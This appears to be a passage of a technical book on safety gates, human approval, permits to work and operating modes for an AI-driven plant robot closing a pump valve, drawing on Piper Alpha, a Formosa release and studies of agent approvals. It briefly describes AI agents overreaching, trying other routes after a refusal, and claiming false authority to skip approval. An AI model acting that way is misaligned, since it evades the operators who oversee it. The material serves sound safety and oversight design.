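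The idea of letting a simple, trusted component overrule a more capable one predates language models. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a high-performance controller runs the machine, and a simpler, far more thoroughly verified controller can take over. This suits hazards that come from the movement itself, such as an arm swinging too fast. But an arm can close the wrong suction valve without making an unsafe movement, so the gate also needs information about which valve it is and what state the pump is in.

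A gate in the equipment's controller doesn't depend on the robot. If HV-101 had a motor, R1 could send its request over the network, and the controller could refuse it while P-101 was running. The refusal would work equally well against a faulty robot, a mistaken operator or an intruder with a stolen login. Where a valve is powered, a site should therefore have the robot request the movement and forbid it to use the handwheel, because turning the wheel would bypass the gate.

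### Controls that work for anyone

A program has to send a request to a server to open a file, and the server can require proof of authority first. A handwheel has no such check, so any person or robot that can reach it can turn it. A pushbutton closes the same contact whether it is pressed by a finger, a gripper or, by accident, a robot's elbow.

The plant's software therefore cannot block R1 from turning a hand valve. If the valve has a position switch, the controller receives a signal only after the stem has moved. Without a switch, the first sign that R1 has shut the wrong valve may be falling pressure at the pump inlet. If the pump has a low-pressure trip, the trip may then stop the pump in time to prevent damage.

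Permission is a little easier to enforce on buttons, because most of them send a signal through the machine's controller. Engineers can program the controller to block the start signal unless the guard door is shut or an operator has released the panel. But the signal doesn't identify who pressed the button, so once the panel is live for a mechanic, a robot standing next to her can use it too.

Plants have managed with such controls because workers judge for themselves whether to act, as when an electrician recognizes the wrong breaker and leaves it alone. A "do not operate" sign depends entirely on that judgment. A robot can comply with the sign only if its AI model detects it, reads it correctly and acts on it, so the decision again depends on the model.

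For hand-operated controls, the gate therefore has to be either in the robot or on the control. If the gate is in the robot, a list of permitted contacts is safer than a map of forbidden ones, because the map won't show a temporary hose valve fitted yesterday. R1 should be able to touch only the control in its current grant and harmless things such as doors and its charging station. The limit has to cover the whole robot, because its base can also move a lever by reversing into it.

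A site can fit a locked cover to the control itself, chain the valve in position or remove the handwheel. Some equipment can also have trapped-key interlocks, which release a key only when the equipment is in a safe position. These devices stop any robot that is not strong enough to break them, whatever its manufacturer or software. However, robots with fingers create a new weakness. A key on a hook beside the valve reminds people to think before they use it, but R1 can reach the key and would not treat it as a reminder.

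Fitting a device to every hand valve would be expensive and would slow down the people who use the valves. Fitting devices only where one wrong turn could cause serious harm, and relying on the robot's own gate elsewhere, makes more sense. Temporary measures can also help, such as having the field operator chain the neighbouring pump's suction valve open while R1 works in pump bay 1.

### R1 at the valve

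R1 needs a check on its request and another on its movement. At 13:20 its planning model outputs a request to close HV-101. A small computer on the robot, separate from the one running the planning model, contains the gate and evaluates the decision rule. The plant's controller supplies the signal that P-101 has stopped. The discharge valve has no position switch, so a field operator has to confirm that it is shut. If any condition in the rule is false or unknown, the gate keeps the arm's drives from moving the hand towards the valve.

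If all the terms are true, the request passes, but it identifies the valve only by name. A second AI model uses the cameras to turn "close HV-101" into movement, and it may choose the wrong handwheel. The log would then show a valid request for HV-101 while the robot was cutting off the supply to the neighbouring pump.

The gate therefore also confines the hand to a box around HV-101, half a metre on each side, out of reach of every other control. Within the box, the gate allows only clockwise turning, at up to the grant's limit of 40 newton metres of torque. The torque limit protects the valve but would not stop the hand from turning the neighbouring valve by mistake, since that valve turns just as easily.

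The box is in the right place only if R1's information about its own position is correct. The two pumps look alike, and if R1 has mistaken one for the other, the box will be around the wrong valve and every movement inside it will pass. Identifying the valve independently reduces this risk. A sensor in R1's wrist could read a short-range radio tag on the valve and send the tag number to the gate without going through the AI model. R1 would then turn the wrong wheel only if it was wrong about its position and the tag was also wrong. Someone could still swap the two tags when fitting them, so a person has to check them after installation.

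### What a gate caught in simulation

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) tested a similar gate. The AI agent can act only through a "runtime governance layer" between it and the robot. The layer checks whether the robot may use a given skill, then whether this particular use stays within limits such as force, speed and location. It keeps monitoring the action while it runs. If the layer crashes, the robot halts.

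The study ran 1,000 randomized trials in simulation, using an arm on a mobile base with six skills and four sets of site rules. In about half of the trials, the agent attempted something unauthorized, for example entering a forbidden zone. In the rest, the action was permitted at the start and something could then go wrong, such as a person coming too close. The team compared its layer with five baselines:

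| Method | Unauthorized actions intercepted | Unsafe continuation |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules checked before the action | 59.5% | 100% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 100% |
| RoboGuard-style guardrail | 96.2% | 100% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 22.2% |

Unsafe continuation means the robot carries on after a violation has begun. AutoRT screens each proposed task against a written constitution. RoboGuard is a two-stage guardrail, and in the study's version the second stage repeats the check with force and speed limits 10 to 15 percent stricter. Qin and colleagues rebuilt both systems for their simulator, so the results may not hold for the originals.

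All three methods used the same checks, so their identical interception rates do not independently confirm one another. RoboGuard's second stage added nothing here, presumably because stricter force limits can't detect a missing permission. Both checks in the new layer mattered. In a separate comparison, the complete layer intercepted 97.2 percent of unauthorized actions, compared with 50.9 percent without the check on the skill and 56.7 percent without the check on its particular use.

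The fall in unsafe continuation does not show how well a real monitor would detect violations, because the researchers set the simulated monitor's probability of detecting them, depending on the site rules. The overall detection rate of 61.3 percent largely follows from those settings, and unsafe continuation fell to zero when the researchers raised the probability to its maximum. Detection was lowest for people coming too close, at 24.8 percent, because the monitor ignored them under most of the site rules. The study does show that a robot needs monitoring during the action as well as a check beforehand.

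The layer blocked none of the 493 authorized actions, according to the paper because the simulation had a clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. In a real pump bay, with half-legible tags and outdated drawings, such a layer will sometimes block legitimate work. Speed should be less of a problem. The checks took under a microsecond. Messages between programs on a real robot would add perhaps 100 to 500 microseconds, but each cycle of an arm's control loop typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds.

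### Why 96.2 percent is not a safety integrity level

If R1's AI model proposes one unauthorized action a day, a gate that misses 3.8 percent of them lets through about 14 a year (365 × 0.038). The raw count in the study, 17 missed out of 507, gives about 12. With ten such robots, well over a hundred unauthorized actions would get through each year. A short trial might not reveal the problem, because the chance of no misses in 30 days is about 31 percent (0.962³⁰).

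The harm from these misses depends on the actions involved and what other protection exists. Turning a single wrong valve might do harm even if fourteen unauthorized photographs of a gauge do not. The simulation counted all unauthorized actions equally.

The figure also resembles a safety integrity level (SIL), which safety engineers use to specify how reliable a safety function must be. The levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Under IEC 61508, the basic international standard, a SIL 1 function that the plant seldom needs may fail up to one in ten times it is needed, and a SIL 2 function up to one in a hundred. A miss rate of 3.8 percent therefore looks like SIL 1.

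But that scale applies only to functions the plant needs no more than once a year. For more frequent use, the standard's measure is dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 allows at most one in 100,000 hours. Fourteen misses a year is about one every 630 hours, which is about 160 times the SIL 1 limit.

Even a much better percentage would not establish a SIL, because it is weak evidence of how the gate would fail in a plant. The standard's failure rates are for hardware that breaks down at random. The 17 misses in the study came from context, for instance when the robot used a registered skill in surroundings where the rules did not permit it. A gap in the rules lets the same action through every time the situation recurs, so a site might have no misses for months and then one on every shift. The percentage also depends on the mix of violations, which the researchers chose.

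A SIL also covers how engineers specify, build, test and maintain the whole safety function, from the sensor to the device that cuts the power. A simulated gate has no hardware that can fail, such as a sensor that gets dirty or a relay that sticks. A site can use the 96.2 percent figure as a reason to try a gate of this design, but it shouldn't use the figure in a risk calculation.

### Simple safety functions and AI perception

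Safety engineers prefer simple functions, such as a laser scanner on R1's base that can cut power to the drives whenever anything comes within a set distance. The scanner has few states, so engineers can test them all, and its maker can supply failure rates for its parts. It also works the same way after an update to the AI model.

Simplicity also limits what such a function can do. The scanner can't distinguish a mechanic from a trolley, so a robot that works around people and equipment will stop often. The scanner may also miss someone leaning over a pipe above its beam. For some hazards, no distance or speed threshold would work. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark of language models that direct humanoids, gives the example of a robot that must not hand someone a tool blade-first.

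The argument for putting AI perception inside the safety function is that a camera with a good model might recognize a partly hidden person, or a hand about to reach into the gripper, earlier than a scanner could. Nvidia is working toward this with Halos, its safety system for vehicles and robots, and the international specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 deals with AI in functional safety. If this work succeeds, robots could share space with people without constantly stopping.

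The published evidence does not yet justify giving a general AI model that role. In ASIMOV-2.0, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 recognized risks less accurately in videos than in text, by 40 and 27 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by up to 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 19 centimetres. These were general-purpose models from 2025, and a system built only to detect people might do much better. But Google has also been cautious about its own robotics models. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates the July release, says the feature that stops a robot when a person enters its area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

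*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* recommends using fixed program logic to enforce hard limits with an unambiguous trigger. It also recommends fixed logic for limits that require slowing down, because most of the models failed to work out the right reduced speed, and a separate watchdog to cut off a model that gets stuck repeating tool calls. These recommendations are based mainly on text tests, with some preliminary simulation, but they agree with ordinary safety practice.

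AI perception can still contribute if it can withdraw permission but never grant it. If R1's camera model fails to detect a person, the scanner still works, and if the model raises a false alarm, the job takes longer. This arrangement doesn't help with a hazard that only the AI can detect. In that case, the site has to limit the possible harm by other means, such as a weaker grip or a locked valve, or give the job to a person.

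At HV-101, the tag reader, the force limit and the box around the valve are the simple functions, and the camera model can veto a turn. If the tag reader reports HV-101 but the camera model locates the hand on another valve, R1 does not turn the wheel, and someone goes to check the valve.

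## Approval before hazardous actions

R1's grant for HV-101 requires the control-room operator to agree just before R1 turns the wheel. Plants already get such agreement before people do dangerous work by using a permit to work, a signed, time-limited document that allows a specified hazardous job under stated precautions. *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005), from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes good practice for the petroleum, chemical and related industries.

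### From request to closure

To replace the seal of pump P-101, the mechanics request a permit that identifies the pump and describes the job. Someone who knows the process checks the hazards, such as what the pump contains and how hot it is, and sets the precautions, such as closing the valves and draining the casing. Once these are in place, the shift supervisor signs the permit to issue it. The lead mechanic then signs to accept it and to confirm that she understands the job and its dangers. If the work outlasts the shift, the outgoing crew hands the job over to the next crew. At the end, the mechanics return the pump and the supervisor closes the permit.

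Closing HV-101 is one of the precautions, so R1 has to close it before the supervisor can issue the mechanics' permit. The site needs an approval gate for closing the valve as well as the permit, which covers a job that may last hours. A permit signed in the morning can't show whether the pump is still stopped when R1 reaches the valve.

Software can handle much of the paperwork. It can reject a request without a tag number, refuse to issue a permit while a signature is missing, and end the permit at its expiry time. The hazard check and the acceptance are harder to automate because they depend on a person who understands the job. The *Permit to Work Procedure* (2025) of Queensland Hydro, an Australian utility, requires everyone in the work party to understand the permit, agree to it and sign on. The person in charge must also immediately report any change in the scope of the work. A mechanic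 who has accepted such a permit will stop if she hears liquid moving in a casing that should be empty. R1 can acknowledge receiving the permit, but that doesn't show it would notice the sound or know what it meant.

A site can therefore list R1 on a permit as equipment, as it would a crane, and have a named person, such as the field operator who looks after R1, accept the permit on its behalf. Handover still matters at the 18:00 shift change, even though R1 doesn't leave. If the field operator leaves and nobody on the next shift has accepted responsibility for R1, the robot should stop work.

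### Two permits for one pump

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Most of the physical evidence sank, so Lord Cullen's public inquiry could establish only the most likely cause. Macleod and Richardson summarize its findings in *Piper Alpha*.

The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that was mostly propane. Pump A was out of service for work on its drive coupling, but the work had not started. Under a separate permit, a crew had removed the pump's relief valve, which protects against excess pressure, and almost certainly covered the open pipe with a metal plate called a blind flange. The valve had been one floor up, about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres away. The crew could not refit it that evening because no lifting equipment was available, and the fitter suspended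 the permit until the next day, according to Scott and Bunn in Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018).

About three and a half hours later, pump B failed and would not restart. The operators knew that the coupling job hadn't begun, so pump A looked like a reasonable replacement. They apparently did not know that its relief valve was missing. When they brought pump A back into service, condensate leaked from the loosely fitted flange and ignited. As little as 30 kg may have caused the first explosion.

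The two permits did not refer to each other, and at the shift change the crews discussed the pump but not the valve, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005). Macleod and Richardson place the suspended permits in the safety office, while the Center thinks one was probably there and the other in the control room. Even checking the safety office might not have helped, because staff there filed permits by trade, not by location.

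A database can solve the filing problem only if it records how the equipment connects. A search for "pump A" would have missed the relief valve if the record listed it as a valve on the floor above. Before R1 works any valve, the gate should look up every open or suspended permit on the connected pipework. Suppose an instrument technician has removed a pressure gauge from P-101's suction pipe under her own permit. When the mechanics finish the pump job and close their permit, a request to reopen HV-101 will look harmless to anyone who sees only that job.

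Software would not have fixed the other problems with Piper Alpha's permit system. Cullen found that the procedure was inadequate, people did not follow it, they had too little training, and nobody monitored the system. The Center reports that operations staff often suspended or closed permits without inspecting the job. An electronic form can require a signature, but it can't ensure that the person signing has inspected the job first.

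### Deciding what needs approval

If R1 had to ask before every movement, operators would soon stop reading the requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), a paper on software agents, sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistaken one would do. Rules that forbid an action take priority, other rules allow low-risk actions, and a person decides on the rest.

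In a plant, the need for prior approval also depends on how quickly harm develops. An operator who sees R1's action in the log still has time to reverse it if the damage takes an hour to develop, but if it takes ten seconds, she can prevent it only if R1 needs her approval before acting.

Uncertainty about the state of the plant also makes an action riskier, but asking for approval doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the signal from P-101's motor has dropped out, the operator in the control room has no more information than R1, and her approval would be a guess. Someone has to go and look at the pump before she can decide.

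The least favourable of these factors should determine the treatment. For R1, an invented classification could look like this:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Speed of harm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the gauge on P-101 | A false reading | Yes, by reading again | Slow | No approval |
| Close HV-101, pump stopped | Delay to the job | Yes, by reopening the valve | Slow | One person, just before the turn |
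| Close HV-101, pump state unknown | Damaged pump | No | Minutes | Refuse until someone has checked |
| Close the running neighbour's suction valve | Damaged pump | No | Minutes | Forbidden |
| Reopen HV-101 during the repair | Liquid sprays the mechanics | No | Seconds | Forbidden |
| Open the drain on P-101 | Hazardous liquid on the floor | No | Seconds | Two people, one of them at the drain |

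Closing HV-101 with the pump stopped requires approval even though the potential harm alone might not justify it. This is because the action's classification depends on the pump actually being stopped and the valve actually being HV-101, and a person might catch an error in either.

A full table would cover every valve in every relevant state, but according to the framework paper, a very fine classification is hard to maintain. A coarse classification blocks safe work. A plant could start with broad classes, such as "suction valve, pump stopped", and list exceptions for valves that feed something unusual.

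R1's AI model must not be able to bypass the approval gate by claiming that someone requested the action. If the model reports that the shift supervisor personally asked for the drain to be opened, the gate should still require approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on approvals for software agents, similarly finds that an agent's account of where a request came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

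### What the operator agrees to

Software agents often ask for approval without giving users enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of reports about agents and file systems, describes prompts that show a command but not its effect. A user who approves a routine-looking setup script authorizes whatever code is inside it. An equivalent prompt for R1 would ask "Continue task 4417?" without describing what R1 would physically do.

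*Approve What, Exactly?* examines designs that tie an approval to the exact effect of the action. On 97 harmless office-type tasks, these designs completed every task and needed an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. Simulated approvers answered the prompts, so the result shows that tying approvals to effects doesn't itself obstruct legitimate work, but it doesn't show how carefully people would read the prompts.

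At 13:20, R1 is standing in front of the valve and the control-room operator receives this invented request:

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Turn HV-101 clockwise to the closed stop, once |
| Effect | P-101 loses its feed; no other pump draws through this valve |
| P-101 motor | Stopped since 12:52 |
| Discharge valve | Shut; the field operator checked it at 13:11 |
| To undo | Reopen by hand, about one minute |
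| Approval expires | 13:26 |

The gate should compile the approval request from plant signals and records. If R1's AI model wrote it, the operator would see only the model's account of the situation, including any mistakes.

The operator's approval then counts at a later time t only under this condition:

Approval(t) = Same ∧ Still(t) ∧ (t − t₀ ≤ T)

*Same* is true if the action and the equipment, which R1's wrist reader identifies, are exactly those in the request. *Still* is true if every condition that an instrument can measure holds at the moment of the turn. Here, the motor signal must still show P-101 stopped. The last term is the time limit, where T is the longest the site will rely on an observation that no instrument repeats, and t₀ is the time of the oldest such observation.

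The approval has a time limit because the discharge valve has no position switch. At 13:11 the field operator saw that the valve was shut, and the site treats such checks as valid for 15 minutes, so the approval expires at 13:26. If the 15 minutes ran from 13:21, when the control-room operator clicked "approve", the approval would last until 13:36, by which time the observation would be 25 minutes old.

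Suppose a trolley blocks R1's arm just after the approval. At 13:24 another field operator, busy with a different job, opens the discharge valve. Nobody moves the trolley until 13:31. The motor is still off, the tag is right and every signal matches the request, but the approval is stale because it relied on the discharge valve being closed. By then the approval has also expired, so R1 has to request a new one and someone has to check the valve again.

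If the trolley had moved at 13:25, R1 would have turned the wheel based on a false assumption. A shorter limit narrows this gap, but field operators have to return to the same valve more often. A position switch would close the gap because the gate could check the valve at the moment of the turn.

People who return to interrupted work face the same problem. Queensland Hydro's procedure requires the permit and its controls to be explained again before the crew resumes. For R1, any interruption that outlasts the approval should require a new request, even if the plant appears unchanged. An unanswered request should also require a new one, because silence does not count as approval.

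### When two people approve

R1 needs two people to approve the drain on P-101. IEC 62443-3-3, part of the industrial security standard, provides for such dual approval. Requiring two approvals makes it harder for one intruder or one careless employee to cause serious damage, if the two people check separately.

In May 2005, a two-key lock system failed to prevent the release of about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas, at the plastics maker Formosa's plant in Delaware City. The plant made PVC from the gas, and operators cleaned the reactors between batches. To prevent anyone from emptying the wrong reactor, each bottom valve had a chain with two locks. The cleaning operator held one key, and the control-room operator held the other. The control-room operator handed over the second key, and the cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and emptied a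 batch that was still reacting.

The handover followed policy. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), which is mainly about an explosion at Formosa's Illiopolis plant a year before the handover, the control-room operator had to hand over the key in the control room so that the room was never empty. The second key therefore showed only that two people had talked, because only the cleaning operator had to look at the reactor.

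Going to the wrong reactor among several similar ones is an old mistake in this industry. The Board lists cases that killed four people in Japan in 1961 and one person in New Jersey in 1966. In Baton Rouge in 2003, an operator unbolted a cover and opened the drain of a running reactor, even though it was labeled and he could have heard its agitator turning. R1 faces two similar pumps, so its second approver must be able to see which pump R1 is about to drain.

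Requiring two approvers is a stronger safeguard when their errors are independent. Suppose, hypothetically, that each approver wrongly agrees to 1 percent of requests. If their errors are independent, both wrongly agree in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 0.01 percent. If the second person repeats the first one's error half the time, both wrongly agree in 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of cases, or 0.5 percent. That is fifty times as high, and the second approver only halves the error rate of one person alone.

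| 2,000 requests a year | Joint error rate | Wrong approvals a year |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 20 |
| Two people, independent | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| Two people, half of errors repeated | 0.5% | 10 |

A second approver may also make the first one less careful. If the first approver's error rate rises to 2 percent because someone else will check, and the second misses half of those errors, the final error rate is 1 percent, the same as with one approver.

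The two approvers should therefore rely on different evidence. The field operator stands at the drain, reads the tag on the pump and checks that nobody is standing below. The control-room operator checks the motor, the pressure and the other permits. Each confirms only what he or she has checked. The field operator can confirm only by pressing a button in pump bay 1, which, unlike the key in Delaware City, can't be taken to the other approver.

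### Approval by habit

People who handle approval requests all day may approve them without checking. Most of the recent evidence comes from software agents, whose users answer far more prompts than control room operators would.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had to approve an agent's actions one by one agreed to 96 of 238 requests that went too far, or 40.3 percent. This figure counts bad approvals regardless of cause, and some participants may have read the request carefully and still misjudged it. The cause makes little difference to the damage at a plant, but it matters for the remedy, since fewer prompts won't help someone who doesn't understand them.

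*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of trouble, 105 of which involved user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompts told the user too little. The reports don't show how often approval worked, because they cover only cases where something went wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that someone who keeps approving may be acting from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work, rather than from trust in the agent. A plant should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as evidence that R1 deserves more autonomy.

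Having fewer approval gates would reduce the operator's workload. If ten robots each made 12 requests per shift and a proper check took two minutes, the operator would spend four hours on approvals. At two requests per robot, it would be 40 minutes. But *Approve What, Exactly?* concludes from a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Users may not select these well. In the August experiment, participants who wrote their own permission rules blocked about 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered every prompt. Only 16 people in that analysis had written rules, so the true difference could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. In a plant, process engineers should write the rules, and someone else should review them.

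HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* warns of permit overload at the start of a shift and recommends spreading the work out or providing more people to authorize it. Spreading the work out is easier with robots, since R1 loses nothing by waiting until 10:00 to start a job that isn't urgent.

Batching replaces several approvals with one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes software agents whose users approve a whole plan instead of each step. This would suit a six-valve isolation, because the operator can see the order of the steps and notice a missing one. But each closed valve changes the plant, and by the sixth the plant may no longer match what the operator saw when approving the plan. The gate should therefore check each step's conditions again just before the step runs, and draining should still require separate approval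 even if it is part of the plan.

Better displays help when people can't judge a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action is recoverable, as the "to undo" line does for HV-101, and giving stronger warnings when it isn't. R1's request could also ask the operator which pump will lose its feed, instead of offering only an "approve" button. This takes a few seconds longer, but a wrong answer reveals a misunderstanding before the valve moves.

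A refusal should block any action that would have the same effect, until a person lifts the block. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, after which the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it respected the intended limit. If the operator refuses to let R1 close HV-101, R1 must not look for another valve that cuts off P-101's feed. The gate would stop R1 from closing one because its grant covers only HV-101, but a robot with a broader grant could do so if the refusal applied only to HV-101.

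Sites can also measure whether approval has become a formality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise for more complicated actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes planting wrong requests to see whether reviewers catch them, with a block that stops those requests from being carried out. It argues that if reviewers approve requests without really checking them, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings indicate.

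A plant could test its operators by having R1 occasionally ask to close the neighbouring pump's suction valve, with the gate set to refuse whatever the operator answers. If R1 made 20 such requests in a year, an operator who misses 14 percent of them on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching them all (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test is therefore better at identifying an operator who approves everything than at proving that one is reliable.

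## Operating modes, plant conditions and who is in control

After the control-room operator agrees that R1 may close HV-101, R1 must still be in an operating mode that allows it to do so. An operating mode determines who may command a machine and how. Industrial robots have had operating modes for decades, and R1's decision rule includes them as the term *Mode*.

### Modes and the enabling device

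Part 1 of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot alone, and Part 2 covers the installation that an engineering firm builds around it. A draft of the current Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for robot systems in an industrial environment* (2020), defines automatic mode as the state in which a robot executes programmed tasks. Manual mode lets an operator control it directly. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview from the American standards institute ANSI, the published standard sets requirements for automatic operation and for manual operation at reduced and high speed. ANSI also lists a remote mode, in which a robot typically takes commands from an outside controller instead of its hand-held control unit, the pendant.

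The operator chooses the mode with a selector, often a key switch. Each position allows only one mode, and the operator can remove the key in any position. A technician who turns the switch to manual and keeps the key can work beside the arm knowing that nobody will switch it back to automatic. ANSI notes that access codes can replace the key, but they are weaker protection when software runs the robot, because a program can enter a code.

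In manual mode at reduced speed, the usual limit is 250 millimetres per second. OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety agency, already quoted this limit from the American robot standard of the time.

The person beside the robot also holds an enabling device, usually a switch with three positions. The robot can move only while she keeps the switch in the middle position. If she lets go or squeezes harder, the robot stops, because a frightened person may do either. The switch only permits movement, and she has to press a separate control to start it.

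No software message should be able to stand in for that hand. If a field operator has to free R1's gripper from a handwheel, R1's gate should read the enabling switch directly, without going through the AI model. In automatic mode nobody holds the switch, so the laser scanner and the gate have to provide the protection. R1's modes could look like this:

| Mode of R1 | Who commands it | What R1 needs in order to move |
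|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Fleet software | A true decision rule and a clear scanner field |
| Manual, reduced speed | Field operator beside R1 | Enabling switch held, at most 250 mm/s |
| Remote control | Control-room operator | Live view of the arm, enabling switch held at her desk |
| Maintenance | The technician working on R1 | Release by that technician |

P-101 also has operating modes. If its motor selector is on automatic, the plant's controller may restart the pump a minute after R1 has found it stopped. R1's grant should therefore require that the selector is on "off", not just that the motor is stopped.

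### What changed in 2025

ANSI reports that the 2025 edition almost doubled Part 1, from 50 to 95 pages, and tripled Part 2, from 72 to 223. The foreword to Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists mode requirements, cybersecurity and a division of robots into two classes among the main changes. Both parts now include the rules for people and robots sharing a space, which used to be in a separate document. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be shown to be safe for people to share. A permission grant that limits a robot to one task and one place follows the same reasoning.

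Part 1 now lists the enabling function and single point of control under safety functions, whereas the 2020 draft put single point of control under general control requirements. The move suggests that a maker must show how reliable these functions are, as it would for a speed limit. IDEC, which sells enabling switches, lists local control, remote control and single point of control among the new sections of Part 2.

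According to its scope, Part 2 does not cover hazards from the mobility of a robot mounted on a mobile platform, or from use in potentially explosive environments (ISO, 2025). A site that wants R1 to drive up to a pump full of flammable liquid therefore needs other standards for the driving and the ignition risk.

### When two stations command R1

According to the 2020 draft, single point of control means that only one source can start the robot's motion and no other source can override it. This restriction applies only to starting the robot, and anyone near it must still be able to stop it.

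Suppose R1 begins to turn HV-101 at 13:22 on the fleet software's order. The control-room operator sees on camera that R1's hand has trapped a hose against the wheel. She lifts the hand clear with her joystick and asks a field operator to pull the hose away. The fleet software has no record of her intervention, so it treats the order as unfinished and resends the command to close the valve. The arm swings back to the wheel while the field operator is reaching for the hose.

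The same mistake can also leave R1 idle. If the fleet software detects the joystick and marks the job as taken over, but the operator puts the joystick down and expects R1 to carry on, the valve stays half shut. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the company Xspark AI and several universities, warns that ambiguous shared control can leave each party waiting for the other to act.

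Disabling the joystick would prevent both failures, but then the operator couldn't help when R1 gets stuck. The site needs a procedure for handing over control:

| Step | At HV-101 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The control-room operator asks for control of R1 | The fleet software stays in control until it lets go |
| Release | The fleet software pauses its order and the arm comes to rest | She doesn't inherit a movement in progress |
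| Confirmation | She reads R1's state and accepts control | She knows what she is taking over |
| Takeover | The gate raises the control number from 17 to 18 | Commands that still carry number 17 fail |
| Record | The gate logs both holders, the time and what she saw | Investigators can tell who was in control |

After the release, R1 keeps its grip on the wheel with the drives powered, and a safety function checks that nothing moves. The 2020 draft calls this monitored standstill. For the confirmation, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends passing on the current state, the hazard, the active task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. At HV-101, this means telling the operator that the valve is about half shut, a hose is trapped and the approval runs out at 13:26.

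The control number deals with late messages. The fleet software may send a command just before it releases R1, and a slow network may deliver the command afterwards. The gate has to keep the number because only the gate receives commands from both sides.

A crashed fleet computer can't send a release, so the gate can treat several seconds of silence from it as one, provided the arm is already at rest. The person taking over must still confirm, and if she doesn't, R1 stays where it is.

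Taking control of R1 doesn't give the operator more permission than the grant contains. With the joystick, she can move the hand only within the box around HV-101 and turn the wheel only clockwise. She was also the person who had to approve the turn, so if she now makes it herself, somebody else should approve it.

When she hands R1 back, the fleet software has to go through the same steps and read the valve's position again, because its old plan was based on the valve being open.

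### Conditions that must hold throughout

A valve of this size takes perhaps 20 seconds to close, and much can change in that time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* puts a check called runtime admission between the AI model's proposal and the movement. It covers:

- whether the robot is capable of the task
- the robot's identity, configuration and health
- the surroundings, including people
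- permissions and human supervision
- whether monitoring, protection and a fallback are available
- whether the evidence behind the robot's authorization still applies

The permission system can allow the action, restrict it, refuse it or pass the decision to a person. For example, a robot tested in an empty workspace may have to slow down when somebody comes near.

These conditions have to remain true until the action ends. For each of them, the survey asks for a signal with an update rate, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and someone with the authority to resolve the event. Invented entries for R1 show why one rate won't do for all of them:

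| Condition | Signal | Limit | Response | Who clears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody near the arm | R1's scanner, 25 times a second | 1 metre | Arm halts at once | Field operator |
| Pressure between HV-101 and P-101 | Plant instrument, once a second | 4 bar | Turning stops within 2 seconds | Control-room operator |
| Healthy sensors | Self-test, 10 times a second | One failed test | Arm halts at once | Technician |
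| Communication | Plant controller's message, twice a second | 1.5 seconds without one | Arm halts within 0.5 seconds | Control-room operator |

If the connection drops, R1 can keep turning the valve for up to two seconds, because the gate takes up to 1.5 seconds to detect the loss and the arm takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. In that time the valve closes by another tenth, which a pump that has just restarted can probably tolerate. Two seconds would be far too long if a person's fingers were in the way, so the scanner has to act on the drives directly, without the network. The survey likewise leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection on the robot, because people react too slowly.

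The pressure limit guards against a leaking discharge valve, which no check at the start could reveal. If that valve leaks, liquid flows back through the pump and escapes through the open suction valve, so the pressure rises only as R1 closes the suction valve. R1 then has to stop turning the valve and ask the control room, since its grant doesn't let it open the valve again.

The survey also counts gradual changes as warnings, such as repeated replanning, a worsening grip and frequent interventions by the safety filter. Monitors can fail too, for instance by relying on stale data or raising so many alarms that people ignore them. The survey doesn't test the scheme on a robot, so a site has to find its own limits.

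Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, turns such conditions into a rule for AI agents, the runtime assurance contract. Like R1's decision rule, the contract requires every condition to be true and treats "unknown" as "false". It also requires the agent's policy to have selected "act" as the next step, δ:

Permit = [δ = act] ∧ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ

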